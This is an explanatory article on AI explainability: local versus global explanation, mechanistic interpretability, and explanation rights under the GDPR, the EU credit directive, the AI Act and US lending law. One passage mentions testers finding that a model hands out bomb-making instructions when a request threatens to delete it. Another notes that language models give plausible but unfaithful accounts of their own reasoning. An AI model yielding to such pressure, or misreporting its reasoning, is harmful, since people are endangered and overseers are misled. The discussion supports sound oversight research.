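# Should oversight bodies demand explanations of individual AI decisions or an understanding of the whole model?

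## What is the difference between explaining one decision and understanding a model?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system turns data into an output, such as a credit score, a shortlist of job applicants, a reading of a scan or a page of text. Most such systems are built around a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to many examples. People who ask for an explanation of an AI system may want either a decision-level explanation or model-level understanding. A decision-level explanation is an account of what caused one output, such as the refusal of a loan. Model-level understanding is knowledge of how the model behaves across cases, including cases that have not come up yet. Computer scientists often call the first "local" and the second "global".

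Several kinds of oversight body now ask for an explanation of individual decisions or an understanding of the whole model. Courts hear people who believe a decision wronged them. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal data, some of which cover automated decisions. Bank supervisors examine the models lenders rely on, and medical device regulators decide which diagnostic software may go on sale. AI safety institutes, most of which are government bodies, test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Outside auditors check companies' claims about their own systems. All of them put their questions to the provider, which develops the AI system, or the deployer, which uses it to make decisions.

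Oversight bodies may use explanations for three purposes. The first is to let a person contest a decision, which requires an account of that person's own case. The second is to let a supervisor approve a system before anyone has a decision to contest, which requires knowing how the system will treat people in general. The third is to let an investigator find the cause of something that went wrong. Investigators start from a single event, but they also want to know whether the same cause will lead to others.

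### Token and type causation

Philosophers draw much the same distinction between claims of token causation, which are about particular events ("The drought caused the famine"), and claims of type causation, which are general ("Drowsy driving causes crashes"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives these examples and describes a long disagreement over which kind is more basic. David Lewis and others took type claims to be generalisations about token causes. Hume and Mill explained single cases by general regularities, so that Chris's smoking caused Chris's cancer partly because smoking causes cancer. Ellery Eells thought neither kind was more basic than the other.

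Both attempts at reduction face awkward cases. If a smoker reaching for a cigarette knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet, the reach caused the stain, although reaching for cigarettes does not generally cause stains. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever done it. Overseers of AI may face a one-off failure caused by a chain of accidents that no general description of the system would include, or a dangerous tendency that has not yet appeared in any recorded case.

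Token and type claims also need different evidence. According to *From Type to Token* (2026), statistical regularities across populations verify a type claim, while a token claim depends on what would have happened to this event under different conditions, which may be impossible to establish. Courts have long used the same distinction under other names. The *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, separates general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease), and notes that epidemiology concentrates on the general question. The law needs specific, or token, causation to assign blame, but *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) observes that token causation still has no universal mathematical definition, whereas existing theories define type causation precisely.

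Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), who led a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, use the word "explanation" only for single decisions in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed it, or why did two similar cases come out differently? They treat explanation as one tool of accountability, alongside empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees. Empirical evidence, meaning measures of overall performance, can show that a lender approves more men than women with other factors held equal, and some forms of discrimination are visible only in such measures. But these measures cannot settle who was to blame for one decision. Theoretical guarantees, like the proofs behind encryption, need a more precisely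 specified setting than most real uses offer.

Their most hopeful claim is that an explanation can usually satisfy the law without anyone looking inside the system. An examiner can test whether race affected a loan decision by resubmitting the application with only the race changed. How much this kind of test can reveal depends on the case.

### A lender with a three-term formula

Suppose that a lender computes a score S for every applicant:

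S = 600 + 2I − 1.5U − 40P

Here I is annual income in thousands, U is the percentage of the credit-card limit the applicant uses, and P is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves at 620 or above. Applicants A and B both live in one of those postcodes, and the lender rejects both.

| | Income (thousands) | Card limit used | Score | Score without the postcode penalty | Single changes that would bring approval |
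|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 30 | 60% | 530 | 570 | income of 75, or card use of 0% |
| Applicant B | 45 | 30% | 605 | 645 | income of 52.5, card use of 20%, or a different postcode |

The usual way to explain a refusal is the but-for test, which checks whether the outcome would have been different without a given factor. A counterfactual explanation gives the result by stating which changes to the input would have changed the decision. In A's case, removing the postcode penalty changes nothing, because 570 still falls short. A true but-for explanation to A will therefore mention income or card use and never the postcode. Yet the penalty raises the income A needs for approval from 55 thousand to 75 thousand.

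B's refusal depends on the postcode. But the lender would also have approved B with a slightly higher income or lower card use, so a letter that cites either one is truthful. Because a high enough income outweighs the postcode penalty for any applicant, the lender could send a true counterfactual explanation to everyone it refuses and never disclose that postcodes count, though anyone who read the formula would see that they do.

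The formula also yields the individual explanations. Anyone who has it can enter A's three numbers, then change one at a time to find the value that gives 620, and so derive every but-for statement about A. They can do the same for any other applicant, past or future. This works because the formula is exact, applies to everybody and has only a few inputs, each with a plain meaning.

The but-for test can fail even when the rule is simple. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else, including Alice, a woman with bad credit. The bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither factor passes the test on its own. Common methods of feature attribution, which divide responsibility for an output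 among the inputs, tend to split the blame about evenly between the two. But the bank never checked Alice's credit score, so her gender must have caused the rejection.

Urbaniak and colleagues reach the right verdict with a method from the theory of token causation. They vary one factor while holding fixed something that was true in the actual case, here that Alice had not failed a credit check. A man who had not failed a check would have received the loan, so gender was the cause. Philosophers call this pattern, in which one cause stops another from operating, preemption. The method requires knowledge of the steps inside the bank's procedure. An examiner who could only resubmit altered versions of Alice's application would find that changing gender and credit together gets the loan approved, and would have no reason to blame one more than the other. So the claim that nobody needs to look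 inside holds for simple but-for questions, but less well for cases of preemption.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Explanations can also be false. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the system computed, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. If the lender told B that the refusal was due to a short credit history, B might well believe it, but the formula has no term for credit history. Anyone with the formula can catch this error. Nobody can observe the decision process so directly in a neural network (the kind of model behind most recent AI), so researchers use proxies to judge faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks or models.

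Language models widen the gap because they produce fluent reasons on request. Many also write a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws a parallel with people, who can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated. Readers often find a language model's account of itself persuasive even when its answer is wrong, according to studies that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews. To check without relying on the model's own account, researchers can use resampling. They run the model again from a chosen point in a record, often with one thing altered, and see whether its action changes.

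### Why the weights of a network are not enough

A neural network is also a formula, but a very long one. It may have billions of constants, called weights, and anyone who has them can compute the output for any input, just as with the lender's three terms. Researchers can also read every activation (a number the network computes internally while processing an input), change any of them and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how strange it is that people can have all this access and still not understand the system. They compare it to being a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

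In their view, we lack knowledge at the right level. The weights determine which multiplications the computer carries out, but a human reader can't see from them what procedure those multiplications amount to or what the intermediate numbers represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On their account, someone who understands a set of observations can reproduce them and predict new ones from a shorter description. The lender's formula is such a description, since it condenses any number of loan decisions into one line. A trained network doesn't come with such a formula, so researchers have to look for one.

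This affects single decisions as well. An examiner with the weights can answer any but-for question they think of by running the network again on a changed input. In the lender's case there are three inputs to vary, but a 100-word prompt has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of words to delete or keep, roughly 10³⁰, before considering any substitutions. The weights also have no labels such as "income" or "postcode" to suggest which changes are worth trying. Even a list of changes that flip the output would not show how the network reached that output, and the verdict about Alice depended on how it was reached.

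### Measured behaviour and internal mechanism

A supervisor can learn about a model as a whole without knowing its workings. Without seeing the lender's formula, they could compare all applicants with an income of 45 thousand and card use of 30%, and would find that the lender approves everyone from outside the listed postcodes and no one from inside them. Behavioural evidence like this is model-level knowledge drawn from measured inputs and outputs, such as error rates, selection rates and test results. Here it would be enough to prove that postcodes matter, but it could not exclude a further rule for people missing from the sample, such as a deduction for anyone who has ever sued the lender.

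Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define its explanations as model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Such an explanation traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output instead of reporting a correlation, and evidence could prove it wrong. "Ontic" means that the parts it names really exist in the network and are not convenient fictions. "Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the neural network apart from the software around it, which is narrower than knowledge across cases. They accept that this is a limitation, since people deal with whole systems, and an explanation of the network may not be enough where the surrounding software is complicated.

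Their definition comes with a stricter standard of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. A table listing the correct decision for every possible applicant would be behaviourally faithful to the lender's formula but would describe none of its steps. How close the match must be depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect a guarantee about a safety-critical system to need far more precision than a rough attempt to steer one.

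Overseers currently have mostly behavioural evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) calls it the layer most available to outside auditors, and treats it as the basis of an audit because safety claims concern what a model does. Evidence from inside the network generally requires access that only the developer can give. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) reviewed published work by the UK AI Security Institute and two private testing organisations, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and found that they report what models do under test but do not typically link their findings to internal mechanisms. Suppose testers discover that a model gives out bomb-making instructions when a request includes a threat to delete the model. They know that the safeguard failed, but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says of this example, they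 do not know why, which components were responsible or how to improve the system. However, *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that even readable output from an interpretability tool needs validation, and tests whether audit reports rely on internal evidence from the wrong case.

### Do single explanations add up?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that collecting explanations of a complex model's individual decisions will not lead to an understanding of the model. Most research on explainable AI, they write, follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods and match each to a context. These methods can identify the features that influenced an outcome, or the changes that would have reversed it. But each method picks up one kind of information, much as an EEG measures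 electrical potentials and cannot reveal the structure of the brain. The findings remain unconnected unless someone systematically investigates how the parts work together. Without that investigation, Kästner and Crook think, nobody can anticipate what the system will do in a new situation.

The main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An explanation of that one decision would correctly highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP went by the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's interior found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images.

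The argument does not hold for every model. Applicants can learn how the lender's model works by combining what their letters tell them. A learns that an income of 75 thousand would have been enough, while a colleague with the same card use who lives elsewhere learns that 55 thousand would have been. By comparing letters, they find the postcode penalty. This works because they rightly assume that the lender adds up a few separate factors. Kästner and Crook limit their claim to systems that are opaque because of the scale and complexity of what they have learned, and nobody can safely make that assumption about those systems.

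Kästner and Crook cite work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, as a proof of principle that mechanistic research can supply the missing knowledge. Olah's group identified a set of neurons that detects curves, spread over five early layers and involving about 50,000 parameters. They then built a replacement by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way. This was a severe test of the explanation, but it covered only one component of one image classifier. Kästner and Crook regard decision-level methods as complementary to mechanistic research, and concede that the extra expense of mechanistic research may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They answer the objection that researchers could never keep pace with new models by arguing that findings may carry over from one model to another, and that a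 requirement that takes time to meet might usefully give political institutions time to react.

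## Which explanations does the law owe to people whom AI systems judge?

Most legal rights to an explanation concern a single decision that has already gone against someone. Some entitle the person to a cause, meaning something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Others entitle them to a reason, meaning a factor that the decision-maker considered, and others only to a description of the procedure that turned their data into a result.

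The lender with the three-term formula shows how much these explanations can differ. The postcode was one reason it refused applicant A, though not a but-for cause, since A would have been refused without it. The lender could also accurately describe its procedure as scoring income, card use and postcode without telling A anything about A's own result.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, state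 their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) applies to the controller, the body that determines how and why someone's data is used. If that person asks, the controller must disclose that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words give people a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes scholarly readings that range from a limited "right to be informed" to a full right to explanation. Lawyers disagreed partly because the GDPR uses the same phrase about "logic" in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people when obtaining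 their data. At that point there is usually no decision to explain, so the information can only be general.

Courts have also disagreed about whether the GDPR requires an explanation of the individual decision or only a modest understanding of the whole model. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An adviser to the EU's top court argued that people should receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result.

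### Who made the decision?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to settle who owes an explanation before it could say what the explanation must contain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will keep up with payments and passes it to lenders. The lender then grants or refuses the loan, often with an employee involved, so both SCHUFA and the lender could deny having made a solely automated decision.

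In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to the passage Law360 quotes in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

The court worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The law firm Matheson explains in *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* that the agency would then have had no duty to provide information, because it had made no decision. The lender might have owed the information but would generally not have had it. The ruling puts the duty on the body that knows how the score was produced, and a company can't escape it by having an employee sign off on decisions that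 simply follow the score. But if a lender's staff often depart from the score, the lender probably does not draw strongly on it, and Article 15(1)(h) may give the applicant nothing.

### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment.

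Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. It had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not work out from this how the company had forecast her behaviour. The judgment became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, and CK sued again.

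The Vienna court now had to determine exactly what Dun & Bradstreet owed, and appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data would have earned the same value.

To let CK check all this, the company also had to give her a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

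The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The information CK had received, including the score, showed that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had led the company to treat her as unable to afford €10 a month. If so, the explanation she received was unfaithful, and she could have discovered this only because it was so hard to reconcile with the refusal.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

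The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The court arrived at this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The court also compared translations of "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "relevant" in Romanian, and treated the different senses as complementary.

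The court's main argument, however, was that people need the information to exercise their rights under Article 22, because they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding what led to it. The court therefore ruled that a company does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain its system even if the system is complex.

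This fits a neural network better than it fits the lender in the example, whose formula is probably the clearest explanation it could offer. But the court objected to the "mere communication" of a complex formula. Nothing in the judgment stops a company from sending a simple formula with brief guidance.

The court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Taken alone, this suggestion would let the lender leave the postcode out of its letter to applicant B. But the judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", although press releases are not binding. An address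 is personal data, so a lender that followed the whole judgment would have to tell B that the postcode counted. It is less clear how many possible changes to the data B should hear about, or who chooses them.

The words "actually applied" rule out an account that merely sounds plausible. The CJEU held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the result reported to CK and the actual profiling. But the court did not adopt the expert's list. Nor did it give CK a general right to test whether the company's account was true, although she has a right to check that the data about her is correct. She is therefore owed a faithful explanation, but she may have to trust the company that it is faithful.

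### Trade secrets

Public authorities can see information that CK may be denied. If a controller believes that the information it owes contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because EU law requires case-by-case balancing, so a member state can't fix the result in advance.

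Earlier national cases suggest where the balance may end up. According to Górski, courts in several EU countries held that people need not receive enough information to recalculate their own score. In practice, companies could keep their source code and exact parameters secret, but had to disclose information such as the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation. From such a disclosure, B might learn that location matters, but not that it lowers the score by 40 points.

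Article 15(1)(h) requires the controller to describe the procedure it applied to the person's data, so a general description of the model is not enough. The controller need not single out a cause of the decision, though the court clearly thought that doing so could help.

Górski thinks the whole approach is too technical. A consumer needs a justification, on this view, that sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions and connects them by argument. Górski argues that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during deliberation, so nobody should send a refused borrower a table of weights. That is a fair argument against sending the weights, but a weaker one for not explaining how the system reached its result. A judge's written reasons have to support the judgment by themselves, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if they do not. A lender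 can usually decline to lend for many reasons, so it could write a respectable justification for a refusal that had another basis. CK's experience suggests that consumers need protection against this, and a requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" provides some.

### The new right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumers who apply for credit have had a second right, under *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) applies when a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. Górski points out that this threshold is much lower than the GDPR's, because the processing need not be the sole basis of the decision. A borrower whose application was scored by a program and then reviewed by a loan officer is covered, regardless of how much the officer relied on the score.

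The creditor must give the consumer, on request, a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express their own point of view to the creditor and request a review of both the assessment and the decision (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

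Górski finds it "anything but clear" what the explanation must contain. "Logic" could mean as little as a notice that the lender used an AI system, or as much as the formulas that turned the data into a score. It could refer to how the factors count in general or to how they counted for this applicant. Since the directive borrows much of its language from the GDPR, Górski treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive's meaning. If courts agree, they will presumably apply *Dun & Bradstreet* to the directive and require an account of the procedure that the creditor actually applied. The directive also mentions "effects on the decision", which points more directly than the GDPR's wording to the individual outcome, and so to its causes.

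The directive places the duty on the creditor, so the difficulty in SCHUFA arises again. A lender that buys its scores from an agency will often not know how the agency calculated them. To give its customers a proper explanation, the lender may need a contract that entitles it to that information.

The directive also gives borrowers specific grounds to object. Article 18(3) requires creditors to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A postcode is hard to describe as any of these, so Applicant B could have a good complaint against the lender, but only if the explanation mentioned the postcode.

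### Can anyone use Article 86 of the AI Act yet?

The EU's AI Act contains a third right to an explanation. Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that lawmakers regard as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, applies when a deployer bases a decision about someone on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

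The right in Article 86 also covers decisions in which people took part, because it isn't limited to solely automated decisions. But it may require less explanation than the GDPR right. Suppose an employer explains that its software ranked an applicant fortieth and that it interviewed the top twenty. That describes the system's role fairly well, and arguably the main element of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the applicant came fortieth. Whether the "main elements" include the reasons for the ranking will depend on how courts interpret the term.

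Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead.

On the face of the text, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which hold the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. That delay does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the Service Desk's text shows no amendment to it. Certain provisions have their own starting dates, but Article 86 is not on the amended list of them, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

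Someone who tried to use Article 86 today would still face two obstacles. The first is that it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, among other rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems by their use, and that lawmakers could have delayed Article 86 itself if they had wanted to.

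The other obstacle, Article 111(2), is harder to get around. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The exemption covers the whole Act except the outright prohibitions in Article 5, so it seems to include Article 86. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the exemption also applies by type and model, so companies can keep selling new units of an existing product without additional obligations. On this reading, a hiring tool on sale today would stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027, until its provider significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

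Article 86 is therefore probably in force but almost unusable. Rejected applicants may invoke it, and a sympathetic court could accept the argument from Annex III, but Article 111(2) gives the deployer a strong counterargument.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has an older, more specific duty in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that rejects an applicant, closes an existing account or worsens its terms must state its specific reasons or tell the person how to get them. These must be the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe what the creditor actually considered or scored.

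That is a duty to give reasons, and it can lead to a different letter than a but-for test would. A lender following Regulation B might well have to tell applicant A about the postcode, because the lender scored it and it counted heavily. But creditors need not explain how a factor relates to the decision, so the lender could tell A that the postcode was a principal reason without giving its weight or saying why it was thought relevant.

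The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau took the view that the duty to give specific reasons applies equally to every credit decision, even when a creditor's algorithms are so complex that it can't accurately identify those reasons.

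The second circular, released in September 2023, dealt with creditors who use the bureau's sample form and tick the closest reason on the list. The text the CFPB (2024) later published in the Federal Register gives examples of reasons that would probably be inadequate. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, the creditor should not write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes the profession matters because it affects future earnings. If a creditor cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the creditor would likely need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought. The bureau thought specific reasons were especially important when creditors use complex algorithms, because people may not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file.

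The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The withdrawal did not itself change creditors' legal duties, because the circulars were policy statements and the CFPB had noted in them that they imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. Congress had not amended the Act, and the official commentary to Regulation B already told creditors to disclose the actual reasons for a denial, even if the applicant might not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. Creditors did lose a clear warning that the regulator would not accept complexity as an excuse. A creditor that made that excuse in court would still have to point to an exception in the Act.

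The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately covers anyone who makes an adverse decision based at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on a person. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and the key factors that lowered that person's score, generally no more than four, in order of their effect. This comes closer to requiring causes than Regulation B does, but these are causes of the score, not of the refusal. Listing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which also requires the lender to give its own reasons. American law thus requires two explanations in the situation the CJEU faced in SCHUFA, one for the agency's score and one for the lender's decision.

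States can add duties of their own. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

### What a rejected job applicant can ask for

Lawmakers have given borrowers far more than job applicants. The table shows how far each duty reaches into hiring.

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain | Main type of explanation | Does it cover a rejected job applicant? |
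|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller, which may be the company that supplied the score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Procedure | Yes, if the rejection was solely automated |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor | The credit assessment, including its logic and its effects on the decision | Procedure, and to some extent cause | No |
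| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Procedure and reasons | Yes, but probably not in practice before December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The creditor | The specific principal reasons | Reasons | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Anyone who acts on a consumer report | The credit score, if they used one, and the key factors behind it | Causes of the score | Only if the employer used a consumer report |

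For now, a job applicant in the EU has the best chance of getting an explanation under the GDPR. Recital 71 names "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers. That clearly includes a program that rejects applications before any recruiter opens them. Rankings are harder to classify. If software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty, a human took part in the hiring, but the decision about the applicant in fortieth place looks solely automated because nobody read that application.

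The reasoning in SCHUFA should also help job applicants, although that case was about credit. An employer that buys candidate scores from a software company and almost always follows them is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the software company, which is more likely than the employer to know how the scores work.

Where a recruiter actually weighs the software's advice against other things, Article 15(1)(h) probably gives the applicant no right to an explanation. Article 86 would fill this gap, because it covers decisions people make on the basis of a system's output. The postponement therefore harms job applicants more than borrowers, whom the Consumer Credit Directive already protects.

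An American job applicant has a weaker claim under federal law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lending rather than hiring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to notify people they reject because of a consumer report, but an employer that screens CVs with its own program may not have used one. City and state rules on bias audits may require employers to publish figures about a hiring tool, but these describe the model as a whole and would not tell an applicant why the tool rejected them.

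### Medicine: an explanation for the doctor

In American medicine, the most important rule on explanation protects the doctor's judgement and benefits patients only indirectly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's guidance focuses on one of the conditions for this exemption, which is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. This is meant to ensure that they do not have to rely mainly on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

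Under this rule, a developer can choose not to explain its software and submit it to the FDA as a device instead, whereas a lender owes a borrower an explanation. If the developer wants the exemption, the clinician must receive the basis for a recommendation in time to disagree with it. CK, by contrast, learned about her score after the operator had turned her down. The clinician must also be able to check the reasons against the patient and the medical evidence. A faithful list of which inputs moved the model's output could still fail if a doctor could not judge from it whether the recommendation was sound. Software that analyses medical images remains a device however well its output is explained.

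European patients gain little from the rights described above either. Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, while AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device falls under Annex I, according to the law firm Cooley's summary of the Omnibus. The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. But if a hospital's doctors almost always followed the software, a patient could argue from SCHUFA that the software had made the decision.

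## Can current methods say why a particular person was refused?

A lender can give the explanations the law requires only if it can find out why its system refused someone. Credit-scoring models usually work from tables of facts about people, such as their income. The three main methods for explaining a single output of such a model are counterfactual search, LIME and SHAP. All three run the model on altered inputs after the decision, so a lender can in principle apply them to any model. Each method gives a precise answer to a different narrow question. Someone who asks why a lender refused them hasn't specified which of these questions they mean, so the reasons they hear can depend on which one the lender picks.

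### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions and showed how a program can find them. The program leaves the model alone and adjusts the applicant's data until the score reaches the target, while keeping the change as small as possible. It looks for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

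λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered applicant, y′ is the target score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The program gradually raises λ, the weight on the gap between the two scores, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The answer depends heavily on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that input typically varies between people, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that are easier to follow because only one or two inputs change.

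Applicant A, refused by the lender in the earlier example, had an income of 30 thousand, card use of 60%, an address in one of the penalised postcodes and a score of 530, 90 points short. Suppose incomes typically vary by 10 thousand and card use by 15 percentage points. Raising A's income to 75 thousand is then a change of 4.5 units and cutting card use to zero is a change of 4, so the program reports card use, the smaller change. If incomes typically varied by 12 thousand, the income change would be only 3.75 units and the program would report income instead, even though the lender's formula and A's data were the same.

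The postcode is harder to scale. If only a fifth of applicants live in the penalised postcodes, most people have the same value for that input, so its median absolute deviation is zero. The lender can't divide by zero, so it has to decide how big a change a new postcode is. If it counts the move as 1 unit, the nearest approved applicant has a different postcode and card use of about 27%. If it counts the move as 2 units, the lender tells A only about card use.

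Wachter and colleagues ran into similar trouble when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a simple squared distance, their search for counterfactuals produced impossible students, one with a grade average of −1.6 and another with 8.4. Better distance measures gave sensible results. For example, the network would have predicted an average grade for one black student if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and been white. This is good evidence that the prediction for that student depended on race. But, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

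### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and reports the weights as the explanation. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

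L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L is the error of g in reproducing the original model f, πₓ is the weighting by closeness to the applicant, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

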